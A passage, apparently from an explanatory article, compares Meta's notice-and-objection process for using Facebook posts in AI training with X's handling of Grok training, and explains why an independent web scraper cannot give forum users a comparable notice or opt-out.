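Still, the notice gave users who cared and were paying attention a chance to keep their own posts out before training began, which nobody in CommonPool had. Pesch, otherwise a severe critic, thinks Meta gave users more say than its rivals did. Users of X mostly learned from another user's viral post that the platform was training its Grok model on their tweets. But Ben got no message from Meta, and even if he had heard about the training, Meta had no procedure for objecting to posts in someone else's account.

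### Why a scraper cannot do the same

An independent company that copied Ana's forum has no email address for her, so it cannot send her a notice like Meta's. It also has no reliable way to check that someone who objects as "ana_1979" is Ana, whereas Facebook knows which posts are hers because she is logged in when she fills in the form. The company also cannot offer her a setting that hides the post from every later crawler, because only the forum controls the page.

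Because Meta already held the posts, it could also announce the training, wait several weeks for objections, and then leave out the posts of users who objected. A company that scrapes other sites doesn't know whose posts it will find until it has copied them, and by then it has done part of what it would be asking permission to do.

The forum's operator could do most of this for the developer, but the developer would then be getting the data under an agreement instead of scraping it.
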